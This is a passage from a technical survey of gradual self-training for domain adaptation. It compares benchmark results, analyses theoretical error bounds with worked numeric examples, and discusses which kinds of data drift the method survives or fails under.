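| Kumar and colleagues | direct adaptation | 33.0 → 87.9 | 76.9 → 83.8 | 63.5 → 70.4 |
| He and colleagues | direct adaptation | 50.3 → 75.5 | 73.3 → 82.0 | 63.0 → 67.7 |
| Schapiro and Zhao | source model | 25.3 → 93.8 | 86.4 → 93.3 | 69.8 → 74.0 |

Gradual self-training improves accuracy in every cell. The gain is 7 to 9 points on Portraits and 4 to 7 on Cover Type. Absolute accuracies vary much more. Schapiro and Zhao's source model gets 86.4% on Portraits without adaptation, which is higher than Kumar and colleagues' network gets after gradual adaptation.

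The cause of this difference isn't clear. Schapiro and Zhao used a larger network than Kumar and colleagues and trained for 100 epochs per domain instead of 20. But He and colleagues used the same architecture as Schapiro and Zhao and reached only 73.3% with direct adaptation. Both papers also describe the target as the last 2,000 photos. These could be the photos from around 1970 or the last ones in the whole collection, from around 2013, which would be quite different tests.

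He and colleagues also tried three established methods that adapt in one step by making source and target features look alike. Gradual self-training with two intermediate domains was clearly more accurate than the best of these on rotated MNIST (61.6% vs. 51.6%) and Portraits (77.0% vs. 73.8%), but only tied with it on Cover Type (66.9% vs. 67.0%). The one-step methods had no access to the intermediate data, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the method and how much from the extra data.

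A small experiment from a different group, in *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* (2021), supports the same conclusion. The source data form two crescents, one per class, and the target is the same data rotated by 90 degrees. The paper reports about 50% accuracy on the target for a model trained only on the source, and about 40 points more with access to the true intermediate steps. No single classifier can do well on both source and target, because similar inputs have opposite labels, so the gain has to come from changing the classifier as the data change.

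### Weaknesses of the tests

#### One name, several tests

Papers that report results on "Rotated MNIST" don't all use the same data. In the version that He and colleagues use, and in *GDO* (2025), the target is the same 50,000 images as the source, rotated by 45 degrees, so the network has already trained on the same digits upright, with their correct labels. Kumar and colleagues avoided this in their main experiment. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses 4,000 source images and 4,000 target images rotated by 45 to 60 degrees. It also leaves out the 14,000 intermediate photos of Portraits, because it studies methods that create their own intermediate data. Scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable, even when the column headings match.

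#### Settings chosen with target labels

Kumar and colleagues decided how long to train without using target labels, as a developer in practice would have to. Schapiro and Zhao tried several numbers of intermediate domains and report the highest target accuracy they reached with Adam, so their 93.3% on Portraits is probably a little better than a user could count on. In their comparison with one-step methods, He and colleagues likewise report the best of four settings on each data set for their own method, which generates extra intermediate domains.

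He and colleagues suggest choosing settings without labels by treating the target examples with the most confident pseudo-labels as a validation set. This works only if confident predictions are mostly right. In the two-point example, a classifier that got every target label wrong would have passed this check.

#### A known order and a chosen end

The tests provide the intermediate data in the right order. This is a mild assumption for data that arrive over time, since the date gives the order. It is a stronger assumption for a data set like Cover Type, where the researchers had to decide to sort by distance to water.

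The choice of end point matters more. Kumar and colleagues also tried a target 6,000 photos later than the original one, with 20,000 intermediate photos instead of 14,000. Gradual self-training's accuracy fell to 60.6%, compared with 57.4% for pooling and 56.5% for direct adaptation. Guessing gets about 50%, so none of the three classifiers was much use. Long hair on men in the 1970s may partly explain the drop.

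The well-known 84% accuracy therefore depends on where the experiment stopped, and stopping slightly later would have given a much lower figure. In deployment, there is no final domain at which to stop and report accuracy.

### Large pre-trained models

The networks in these tests have remained tiny by current standards. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* still used three convolutional layers with 32 channels each. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) trained a three-layer network on the same four data sets, including Color-Shift MNIST, on graphics cards that could handle a far larger one. Both include gradual self-training as a baseline.

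The web photos used to train a large image model very probably include faces and hairstyles from every decade. With such a model as the starting point, accuracy on Portraits might drop much less or not at all. We can't tell from the benchmark results above, because they all come from small networks.

There is some evidence from ordinary domain adaptation, where a model has to adapt from source to target in one step, that training on unlabeled target data can improve on the accuracy of a large pre-trained model. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026) compares CLIP with DIFO++. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions, and it can classify images by matching them to class names without any training on the task. DIFO++ uses CLIP to help adapt a source model to unlabeled target data. DIFO++ was more accurate than CLIP on every task. It also beat a weighted average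 of the predictions of CLIP and the source model by 6.2%.

These tasks have no intermediate domains, so they don't show whether small steps would still help a model like CLIP. Portraits could be used to test this directly with little compute, by training a linear classifier on CLIP's features for the photos from 1905 to 1935 and measuring its accuracy on the photos from around 1970. If accuracy stayed close to 98%, gradual self-training would have little left to recover on Portraits.

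## How fast do errors build up along the way, and how many steps are best?

Theorem 3.2 bounds the loss after a single step of self-training. Over several steps, each classifier learns from the previous classifier's imperfect labels, so errors can compound. Kumar and colleagues bound the resulting loss by applying the theorem once per domain.

Write k for the factor 2/(1 − ρR), s for the sampling term and Lₜ for the loss after t steps. Then

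Lₜ₊₁ ≤ k · Lₜ + α* + s

Suppose that α*, the lowest loss any classifier can achieve on a domain, is never larger than the source loss L₀. After T steps, the source loss has picked up a factor of k^T. The amounts added along the way grow too, and they form a geometric series that sums to less than k^T · (L₀ + s). Because k is at least 2, the total simplifies to Corollary 3.3:

loss after T steps ≤ k^(T+1) · (L₀ + s)

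If each step is a third of the margin, k is 3. With a source loss of 1% and unlimited data, the corollary limits the loss to 9% after one step, 27% after two and 81% after three. After four steps the limit is 243%, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 100%. The corollary is slightly looser than the recursion it comes from. If a perfect classifier exists on every domain, the recursion limits the loss to 27% after three steps and 81% after four, and its limit exceeds 100% after five.

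Limited data make this much worse, because the factor also multiplies the sampling term. In the setting of the two-point example, again with δ = 0.05, keeping the contribution of s below 10 points after three steps takes about 50 million unlabeled examples per domain.

The corollary is uninformative for the yearbook photos. Gradual self-training takes eight steps there, and k is at least 2 even if the data don't move, so the bound on the loss grows at least 256-fold. The network's error grew only about eightfold, from 2% to 16%, or about 30% per step, and some of that increase came from harder photos rather than self-training. On rotated digits, the error rose from 2% or 3% to 12% over 22 steps.

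### A drift that doubles the error

In Example 3.4 of Kumar and colleagues, the error grows exponentially even with unlimited data and a perfect classifier available at every step, so the exponential growth isn't just due to a loose proof.

All examples lie on a line, and R is 1. The source classifier has its boundary at 0 and labels everything to the right of it positive. Half of the data are negative examples at −10, which never move. Nearly all the positive examples are at 1, exactly one margin from the boundary. The remaining positive examples, 1% of all data, are at −1, where the classifier mislabels them.

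Small groups of positive examples now move left from 1 by 2/3 per step, to 1/3, then −1/3, then −1. The first group makes up 0.5% of the data. Two steps later a group of 1% starts moving, then 2%, then 4%, and so on.

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 16.5% | 32.5% | 50% |

When a group arrives at 1/3, the classifier still labels it correctly, but the loss is 2/3 because the group is close to the boundary. Shifting the boundary left would reduce this loss and keep the group on the correct side when it moves again. But the shift would raise the loss on the misclassified examples at −1, which have negative pseudo-labels. Those examples outnumber the new group (1% against 0.5% at the start), so self-training leaves the boundary where it is. The group then crosses the boundary, gets negative pseudo-labels,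 and helps keep the boundary in place when a group twice as large arrives.

The number of existing errors determines how many new ones the drift can add, so errors grow exponentially. By step 14, all positive examples have crossed the boundary and the classifier labels everything negative. A boundary at −5 would have classified every example correctly at every step.

The positions above differ from the published ones. Kumar and colleagues move each group from 1 to 0.5 and then to −0.1, where it stays. That version doesn't work as printed, because in the first intermediate domain a classifier with b = 0.5 has a loss of 1% on the pseudo-labels, while the old classifier has 1.15%. Self-training would therefore switch to the new classifier, which gets every example right. Moving the groups on to −1 fixes the example without changing the error rates.

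Kumar and colleagues' analysis, which they call tight, is tight in its exponential form but not in its rate. With steps of 2/3 of the margin, k is 6, and the recursion allows an error of 6% after one step, 36% after two and any error after three. In the example, the error eventually doubles every two steps, which is growth of about 40% per step.

The drift in the example is also contrived, because it moves the positive examples in groups just small enough not to move the boundary. If all the positive examples at 1 had moved together, they would have far outnumbered the misclassified ones and the boundary would have followed them. Kumar and colleagues conclude that slower error growth would require stronger assumptions about the data or a different algorithm, and they think a better algorithm is unlikely.

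### Retraining when nothing has changed

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and no shift, the loss after T rounds of self-training is at most (T + 1) times the source loss. One round can nearly double the loss even without shift, but the bound rules out the 2^T growth that would result if every round did so.

The proof uses a quantity U, the classifier's loss measured against its own predictions. U is high when many examples lie near the boundary, and it is never higher than the loss against the true labels. A round of self-training can't increase U, because the new classifier fits the old one's predictions at least as well as the old one did, and fits its own predictions at least as well as that. Each round also adds at most U to the loss against the true labels. Since U starts at or below the source loss and never rises, each round adds at most the source loss.

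A classifier that starts with a loss of 1% therefore has a loss of at most 9% after eight rounds without a shift. This limit doesn't apply to Example 3.4 because the drift keeps bringing new examples close to the boundary, which raises U again.

### Adding errors instead of multiplying them

Wang and colleagues replaced the exponential bound with one that grows in proportion to the distance the data travel. They start from a fact about any fixed classifier. If an example moves by a distance d, the classifier's score changes by at most R·d, and the loss changes by at most K·R·d, where K is the steepest slope of the loss function. Averaging over all examples, and counting changes in labels as movement too, gives their Lemma 1:

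difference in loss between two domains ≤ K · √(R² + 1) · W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the domains, and the average version W₁ is enough. Adding up the steps gives

target loss ≤ source loss + a constant × (TΔ + T/√n) + smaller terms

where Δ is the average distance between consecutive domains. TΔ is the path length, the total distance traveled from source to target. For a given source and target, the path length is smallest when the intermediate domains lie on the shortest route between them.

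This is a large improvement for many tiny steps, but not for a few large ones. The table compares the two approaches assuming unlimited data, a perfect classifier on every domain, R = K = 1, and every example moving the full step. The source loss is 1% in every row except the last.

| Path | Multiplying (Theorem 3.2 at each step) | Adding (Lemma 1 at each step) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step of 1/3 | 3% | 48% |
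| 3 steps of 1/3 | 27% | over 100% |
| 10 steps of 0.01 | over 100% | 15% |
| 100 steps of 0.001 | over 100% | 15% |
| Two-point example, 2 steps of 2/3, no source loss | 0% | over 100% |

The additive bound grows with all movement, even when it brings no example near the boundary. The multiplicative bound accounts for the margin, but it at least doubles with every round, however small the step.

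Later work has kept the additive form, including that of He et al. The bound in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* adds up the W₁ distances of the steps, the change in the labeling rule along the path, and a statistical error.

### Why the additive bound doesn't explain the benefit of adapting

Lemma 1 holds for any classifier, including the source model with no adaptation. Applying it once, directly between source and target, gives

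target loss of the source model ≤ source loss + K · √(R² + 1) · W(source, target)

By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from source to target is never longer than the path through the intermediate domains. The unadapted model's bound also lacks the T/√n term and the other sampling terms, so it is lower than the bound for gradual self-training. The additive bound therefore does not predict the large gain from gradual self-training on rotated digits.

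Wang and colleagues' result applies equally well to a classifier that never retrains because of an assumption in the proof. To bound the effect of one round of self-training, they assume that the new classifier gives exactly the same output as the old one on every training example. With enough data, this means that retraining leaves the classifier almost unchanged.

For self-training with hard labels, the assumption behind the one-round result of Wang and colleagues can fail, and so can the result itself. With unlimited data and no shift, the result implies that the loss stays the same, but in the no-shift example of Kumar and colleagues, the loss nearly doubles.

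The additive bound also does not distinguish between training methods that perform differently. Schapiro and Zhao tested sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even when they are changed slightly. It improved gradual self-training by 0.82% on average over four data sets, and the best variants by 1.52%. The bound they derived for it is asymptotically no better than the one for ordinary self-training.

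### The best number of steps

Summing Lemma 1 over all the steps gives a bound that can only get worse as the number of steps T increases. Wang and colleagues noticed that this contradicts experiments in which a moderately large T worked best, so they looked for a term that shrinks as T grows.

They found one by treating gradual self-training as online learning, in which a model sees data in sequence and updates as it goes. A result from research on forecasting time series bounds the loss on the latest data by three things: the average loss over everything seen so far, a measure of how much the latest data differ from the earlier data, and a term that shrinks as the total number of examples grows. Wang and colleagues count every unlabeled example as a separate observation, so the total is nT and the last term is roughly 1/√(nT). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the part of the bound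 that depends on T is

TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT)

The first two terms rise with T and the third falls, so there is a best T. It is

T = [1 / (2 + 2Δ√n)]^(2/3)

The best number of steps T is always less than 0.63, whatever the values of Δ and n, so under this bound, going straight to the target is better than using any number of intermediate domains. The same is true if the path length stays fixed while T changes, in which case the best T is exactly 0.63.

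Wang and colleagues get a larger number of steps by setting a maximum step length. Reaching the target then takes at least the total distance divided by that maximum, and they use this number when it is larger than the formula's. In that case, they are recommending as few steps as the maximum allows. The bound itself gives no reason for having a maximum.

The omitted logarithms could raise the best T above one, but only where the bound is too large to be useful. For a three-layer network with 2,000 examples per domain, the term containing the logarithms is about 27 (2,700%) at T = 1, unless the hidden constants are tiny.

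The older, multiplicative bound explains this better. Wang and colleagues read it as implying that more intermediate domains always hurt, which is true if the step size stays the same. But when the source and target are fixed, adding domains makes each step smaller, which reduces the factor k.

| Number of steps | Step as a fraction of the margin | k | Total factor, k^T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | no limit | no limit |
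| 3 | 2/3 | 6 | 216 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 4 | 256 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 3 | 729 |

For longer paths, the factor is smallest when each step is about 63% of the margin. If steps are larger, too many examples cross the boundary before the classifier is retrained. With smaller steps, the extra rounds add more error than the shorter steps remove.

The 63% figure shouldn't guide practice, because it depends on the factor of 2 per round, and the measured growth on Portraits and rotated digits is far below that. The less error each round adds, the smaller the best step becomes. If rounds added no error beyond that caused by the shift itself, more steps would always be better.

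In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the target error fell and then rose again as the number of steps increased, which fits this account. They kept n, the number of examples per domain, fixed within each curve, so more steps meant more data as well as smaller shifts. Either could explain the initial fall in error. The later rise can't come from a shortage of data, so the extra rounds seem to do harm.

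A method that keeps using the human labels may avoid this rise. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* reports that accuracy improves with the number of intermediate domains and then levels off. Its method, FlowGDA, learns how the network's internal representations move from one domain to the next. At each step it also moves the labeled source examples toward the current domain and trains the network so that the original classifier still classifies them correctly. FlowGDA reached 97.0% on rotated digits and 87.6% on Portraits, compared with 83.8% and 82.6% for gradual self-training. Both this paper and *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* attribute part of the problem with stepwise methods to accumulating errors.

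### When the error need not grow

In Example 3.4, the data could move in any pattern as long as no example moved too far. If the data have a known shape, far less can go wrong.

#### Two round clouds

Theorem 4.1 of Kumar and colleagues assumes that the two classes are round Gaussian clouds of equal size, centered at μ and −μ. The best classifier has its boundary halfway between the clouds, so its weight vector points along μ. Let M be the smallest distance between either center and the midpoint at any point in the shift. Each step may move the centers by at most M/4, and the widths may change freely.

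At each step, the algorithm considers classifiers with weights no longer than 1 and picks the one with the lowest loss against its own predictions. It searches only within a distance of 1/2 from the previous weights, because the reversed classifier has the same loss.

The proof has three parts:

1. When the centers move by at most M/4, the best weight vector moves by at most 1/4.
2. If the previous classifier was within 1/4 of the best one for its own domain, it is within 1/2 of the best one for the new domain. The new best classifier is therefore inside the search region.
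3. No other classifier in the region has a loss as low. To show this, Kumar and colleagues compare the best classifier with any rival and pair each example with its mirror image across the direction halfway between the two. Switching to the rival helps one example in the pair exactly as much as it hurts the other, and the data are denser at the one it hurts.

The final classifier is then exactly the best one for the target, no matter how many steps it took. The source classifier may point about 14 degrees away from the best direction, and the first round of self-training corrects this completely.

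The best classifier can still make many mistakes if the clouds overlap: with centers one standard deviation from the midpoint, it gets 16% of examples wrong. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and an algorithm that always finds the lowest loss in the search region, and Kumar and colleagues leave open whether self-training does so. Gradual self-training still worked well in their experiment with drifting Gaussians, even though the Gaussians weren't round and the data was limited.

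#### The compatibility function

Saberi, Najafi and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a general condition for when errors grow. They assume that all the domains belong to a known family of distributions, such as pairs of round Gaussian clouds. They measure the distance between domains by how far the inputs move, plus a penalty λ for every label that changes.

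Their compatibility function, g, describes how hard it is to prepare for the next domain in a given family. For any member of the family, g(r) is the loss that the best single classifier can guarantee on all other members within distance r of it.

The method trains a classifier to do well on the worst distribution in the family that could come next, and uses it to pseudo-label the next domain. Wrong pseudo-labels make it less certain where the true distribution is, so the method has to prepare for a larger region when its error is higher. If the current error is u and the step is at most η, the radius it needs is 2λu + η, and the next error is at most

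g(2λu + η)

Applying this T times bounds the final error. The steepness of g determines how much of the current error passes on to the next step. In the table, the error starts at 1% and every step is assumed to add 1.5 percentage points of new error.

| Share of the current error passed on | After 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice | 3.5% | 8.5% | 78.5% | no limit | no limit |
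| All of it | 2.5% | 4% | 8.5% | 16% | 31% |
| Two thirds | 2.2% | 2.9% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The row with two thirds corresponds to a corollary of Saberi and colleagues, which requires g to rise with a slope of at most 1/(3λ). The error then stays below a fixed limit however long the path is. If g is flat, earlier errors have no effect. If every distribution in the family has a clear gap between the classes and the steps are small enough, both g and the error are zero.

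For round Gaussian clouds, g is flat as long as no step exceeds L/3, where L is the smallest allowed distance from a center to the midpoint. Saberi and colleagues prove that the error on the last domain is at most exp(−L²/18σ²) for any number of steps, where σ is the width of the clouds.

This limit is very loose, although they describe it as close to the best possible error. At L/σ = 6, it is 13.5%, while the best classifier is wrong about once in a billion examples. At L/σ = 2, it is 80%, compared with 2.3% for the best classifier. The limit is below 50%, the error of random guessing, only when L/σ is above 3.5.

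The version for limited data is more demanding. It requires L to be at least 11σ, and with 100 features and ten steps, guaranteeing an error of about 12% takes about 37 million unlabeled examples per domain.

#### Knowing the family in advance

The method requires the family of distributions in advance. Saberi and colleagues prove that without this restriction, g is no longer flat even for Gaussian data, because the method has to allow for distributions that can't occur. The error bound then depends on the step size η through η^(1/2^T), which for η = 0.0001 is 0.01 after one step, 0.1 after two and 0.75 after five. The advantage of small steps therefore soon shrinks, and the bound levels off at a value that depends on how well separated the clouds are.

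The result for Gaussians extends to a broader family in which the data spread out smoothly and a smooth map turns each domain into the next. The final error again doesn't depend on the number of steps, but someone still has to choose which maps to allow.

In their experiment, that choice probably helped. They rotated handwritten digits by 15 degrees per domain, up to 60 degrees, and their method was 8 points more accurate on the last domain than gradual self-training. The generator of possible next domains used a module for geometric image transformations, which include rotation. A developer who doesn't know what kind of drift to expect couldn't build in this knowledge.

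#### Fresh labels

Errors also stop accumulating if new labels keep arriving, even unreliable ones. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) studies linear classifiers whose correct boundary drifts over time, with labels that are sometimes wrong. If every label has the same chance of being wrong, the error stays within Δ^(1/3)/γ of the best possible, up to constants and logarithms, where Δ is the drift per step and γ is the margin. This bound doesn't depend on the number of steps, so the learner can continue indefinitely, but halving the bound requires the drift to be eight times slower.

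This kind of noise is independent of the classifier, so the mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples. But pseudo-labels are wrong exactly where the classifier is wrong, and in Example 3.4 those mistakes all push the boundary in the same direction.

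## Which gradual changes does the method survive, and which defeat it?

A sequence of domains can change slowly even when some examples change a lot in a single step. Kumar and colleagues tested such a sequence with rotated digits. They kept the source and target as before, but at each step they replaced another 5% of the images with ones at the target's angle of 55 to 60 degrees, instead of turning all the images a little further. In the first of these 20 domains, 95% of the digits are nearly upright and 5% are strongly rotated, and by the tenth the split is 50/50.

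Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy on the target, about the same as direct adaptation (33.0%). With steadily rotating images it had reached 87.9%.

The source network labels only about a third of the strongly rotated digits correctly. In the mixture sequence, these digits appear at full rotation in the first step, and the sequence never includes digits at 20 or 40 degrees to link them to the upright ones. Each later domain contains more of them, mislabeled in the same way.

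The mixture changes less per step in total variation, because each step moves only 5% of the probability, whereas turning every digit by 2.6 degrees moves almost all of it. But in W∞ the rotation changes less, because some digits turn by about 55 degrees in a single mixture step.

W₁, the average distance, doesn't reflect the problem either. Each mixture step moves 5% of the images all the way from source to target, which covers a twentieth of the W₁ distance between the two. The 20 steps therefore add up to exactly that distance, the shortest any path can be. The additive bound of Wang and colleagues grows with path length, and its path-length term is no larger for the mixture than for the rotation, although the mixture ends up 54 points less accurate.

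### Clusters that travel

A one-dimensional example shows how far clusters can move. The negative class fills the interval from −2.5 to −1.5 and the positive class fills the interval from 1.5 to 2.5, leaving a gap of 3. With R = 2/3, the margin is 1.5, half the gap, so only a boundary at 0 has zero loss.

Both clusters now move right by 1 at each step. After one step the right edge of the negative cluster is at −0.5, still left of the boundary, so all the pseudo-labels are correct and retraining moves the boundary to 1. After ten steps the clusters are centered at 8 and 12, the boundary is at 10, and the error is still zero. The source classifier would label all of these points positive, as would direct adaptation. If the shift had instead been a mixture, with a growing share of points at 8 and 12, the classifier would have labeled all the new points positive from the start.

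An input at position 2 was positive in the source domain and is negative after four steps. This is real concept drift by the usual definition, stated in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026), because the probability of the label given the input has changed. Self-training follows the change without labels because the negative points moved to position 2 gradually.

Steps of less than 1.5 keep every point on the right side of the boundary. A somewhat longer step can also work. If the clusters move by 1.9 at once, 40% of the negative cluster crosses the boundary, so 20% of all pseudo-labels are wrong. A new boundary in the gap between the clusters fails to match those 20%, while a classifier that calls everything positive fails to match the 30% that are still labeled negative. Self-training therefore picks the boundary in the gap, which classifies every example correctly. Above a step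 of 2, most of the negative cluster has crossed, and calling everything positive fits the pseudo-labels better.

Research on data streams has found similar limits. *Comparative Analysis of Extreme Verification Latency Learning Algorithms* (Umer and Polikar, 2020) reviews methods that receive labels only at the start of a stream. One of them, COMPOSE, needs new points only to lie closer to their own class's previous position than to any other class's, although researchers had thought each class had to overlap its own previous position. On the line, that again means steps below 1.5. Another method, SCARGC, matches the centers of new clusters to the nearest old centers, which works here for steps below 2.

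### Clusters that meet

Now the two clusters move toward each other from the same starting positions, each by 0.25 per step. They touch after six steps and coincide after eight. They then separate, and after 16 steps the unlabeled data look exactly as they did at the start.

Each domain's unlabeled data are the same whether the classes passed through each other or met and turned back. The data are also symmetric around 0, so self-training can keep its boundary at 0 throughout.

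| Step | Centers of the two clusters | Error if the classes pass through | Error if they turn back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 and 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | −0.25 and 0.25 | 25% | 25% |
| 8 | both 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | −0.25 and 0.25 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 16 | −2 and 2 | 100% | 0% |

No method without labels can guarantee an error below 50% here, for the same reason as in the two-point example. Smaller steps don't help, because the information is lost when the clusters coincide. This is why the Gaussian theorems limit each step to a fraction of the clusters' distance from their midpoint.

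Two classes can swap places without harming gradual self-training if their clusters never meet. This is impossible on a line, but in a plane the clusters can go around each other. Suppose the clusters are discs of radius 0.5 centered at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and the data rotate about the origin by 10 degrees per step. No point moves more than 0.44 in a step, which is less than the margin of 1.5, so the boundary turns with the data. After 18 steps the classes have swapped places and gradual self-training makes no errors. The source classifier misclassifies every point, and direct adaptation can't improve on it because the unlabeled target data look the same as the source data.

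### Letting correct labels spread

In the example with a step of 1.9, the correctly labeled majority of a cluster outvoted the rest. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turn this into a condition that works for neural networks and for clusters of complicated shapes. Two examples are neighbors if small changes to each, such as a slight shift in pixel values or a standard image alteration, can produce the same result. A class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if, for every subset V that holds at most a share a of the class,

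share of the class in V's neighborhood ≥ the smaller of c × (share in V) and 1

One condition implies that no small part of a class is isolated from the rest. A separation condition adds that at most a fraction μ of examples lie so close to another class that a small change can alter their true label.

The classifier has to fit the pseudo-labels and also give neighbors the same label, which Wei and colleagues call input consistency. A wrongly labeled region has many correctly labeled neighbors. A consistent classifier that kept the wrong labels would have to mislabel those neighbors as well and so disagree with even more pseudo-labels. Correcting the region fits better. If fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong and c is above 3, then

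new error ≤ [2/(c − 1)] × (share of wrong pseudo-labels) + [2c/(c − 1)] × μ

Here c also cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of wrong labels in the worst class. If c = 6, the classes are perfectly separated and 10% of the labels are wrong, the new error is at most 4%. Wei and colleagues show that round Gaussian clouds, and smooth distortions of them, can reach c = 6 for subsets of up to 16% of a class.

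The loss bound in Theorem 3.2 at least doubles at every step, but here the factor is below 1, so the error need not keep growing over a long sequence. If each step of the shift adds wrong labels on 5% of the examples and retraining then cuts the total to 40% of its size, the error settles at about 3.3% however many steps follow. Saberi and colleagues build their broader family of distributions on a two-sided version of the same condition, which also limits how fast a neighborhood may grow.

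#### Spreading labels through pooled data

The method in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) uses no pseudo-labels on the target. It fits a teacher's labels on the source only and requires consistent predictions on source and target together. The teacher can be wrong on the entire target, as long as it favors the correct class in each source subgroup by a margin γ and each source subgroup connects to its counterpart in the target.

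If the two don't connect directly, a third unlabeled data set can bridge them. Cai and colleagues call this domain extrapolation, and intermediate domains are one way to supply the bridge. The target error is then at most

[the larger of (c + 1)/(c − 1) and 3] × 4κrμ/γ

where r limits how much any subgroup's share may grow from source to target, and κ measures how thinly the bridging data cover the source and target.

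This result doesn't depend on the order of the data, although order mattered greatly in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, where pooled self-training reached only 38% accuracy on rotated digits. But their method didn't explicitly require neighboring images to get the same label.

A long path also makes the bound weak. Suppose a class moves through 20 equal domains that don't overlap, and neighborhoods reach one domain ahead. The first ten domains hold half the data, or 55% with their neighbors, so c is at most 1.1 and the bracket is at least 21. With κ = 20, r = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound guarantees an error below 10% only if fewer than about one example in 19,000 lies close to another class.

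#### What remains untested

The condition concerns the whole distribution, including examples nobody has collected. In a finite set of photos, hardly any two are close enough to be neighbors. Wei and colleagues therefore used BigGAN, a network that generates images, to search for neighbors. Their classifier mislabeled 6.3% of the generated images, and 20% of images had a mislabeled neighbor, which gives an expansion factor of about 3.2, just above the required 3. But the condition must hold for every small subset, and the test checked only one. The test also used a single domain, with no shift.

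The experiments with real shifts gave mixed results. When a network moved from plain handwritten digits to digits on colored backgrounds, pseudo-labeling raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.7%, and adding consistency raised it to 79.8%. On photographed house numbers, the same steps raised accuracy only from 35.8% to 38.3% and then to 41.7%. Under the theory, weaker connections between the correctly and wrongly labeled house numbers would explain the smaller gains, but nobody measured those connections.

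Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object that both earlier analyses need classifiers that give almost every example the same label as *all* its neighbors, which ordinary training doesn't produce. Their version needs agreement with only most neighbors. They also note that checking every subset exactly is coNP-complete, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. They propose a heuristic that checks only the sets of mistakes a given kind of classifier could make.

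They tried it on film reviews, using a crude rule that labeled a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible" and negative if the reverse. For negative reviews, they measured an expansion of 0.85 (on a different scale from that of Wei and colleagues), and the trained classifier had an error of 4%, compared with 11% for the rule. For positive reviews, the expansion was 0.50, and the classifier's error was 35%, compared with 33% for the rule. The measurement predicted where self-correction would happen, which is encouraging, but it needs true labels to identify the mistakes, so a developer who has only unlabeled data from a drifting stream can't run it.

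### Changing class proportions

Theorem 3.2 assumes that class proportions stay the same, but its proof uses this assumption only once, to replace the new domain's class proportions with the old ones. If no class's share grows by more than a factor of r in one step, the same argument still works, allowing for r times as many wrong pseudo-labels. For example, r = 1.1 if the share of female students rises from 50% to 55%.

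These averages can hide the loss of a rare class. If the classes overlap and one shrinks to 2% of the data, self-training can stop predicting it altogether while the overall error rises by at most two percentage points. The pseudo-labels then contain no examples of that class, so the classifier won't recover it even if it becomes common again.

Well-separated clusters reveal a change in proportions without labels, because one visibly gains points relative to the other. With overlapping clusters, the change also alters the correct answer for some inputs. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* derives this from Bayes' rule:

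p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

If a yearbook photo is equally typical of both sexes, the chance that it shows a female student is 50% when half the students are female and 70% when 70% are. Unlabeled data may not be enough to tell whether the proportions changed or the appearance of each class did.

### A new class

Self-training can only assign labels that the source classifier was trained on. If a third class appears at position 6 on the line, the classifier labels it positive with high confidence because the points are far from the boundary. The bound of Cai and colleagues gives no guarantee here, since the share of a subgroup missing from the source grows by an infinite factor. The stream method SCARGC also assumes that the number of classes is known and fixed.

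A new cluster that appears away from the others is easy to spot in the inputs, but unlabeled data don't show whether it is a new class or a new variety of an old one, such as people with a new hairstyle. A new class that splits off slowly from an existing cluster is even harder to identify, because self-training gives it that cluster's label at every step.

### A changed labeling rule

If the correct labels change while the distribution of inputs stays the same, no monitor that uses only the inputs can detect the change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a short proof. The distribution of any statistic computed from the inputs alone depends only on the inputs' distribution, so if the inputs' distribution doesn't change, neither does the statistic's. In the paper's simulations, changes of this kind moved every monitored quantity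 by exactly zero.

Changes in the inputs are much easier to detect. According to *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), detecting them amounts to testing whether the data depend on time, and under broad conditions some tests can detect any such dependence.

In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) compared detectors on simulated streams of 20,000 examples with a change halfway through. A detector that looked only at the inputs caught a change in the inputs alone within 1,000 examples, but missed every change in the labeling rule. Oda's detector, which also uses labels, caught all the changes within 500 to 1,650 examples. When the labels arrived 1,000 examples late, it detected rule changes 1,000 examples later. In one of the streams, a model that never adapted was 60.4% accurate after the rule changed, compared with 86.2% for one retrained on fresh labels.

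Gradual adaptation methods generally assume that the meaning of the labels stays stable along the path. *SWAT* (2025), which gradually aligns the features of neighboring domains, states this assumption in its setup.

### One abrupt jump

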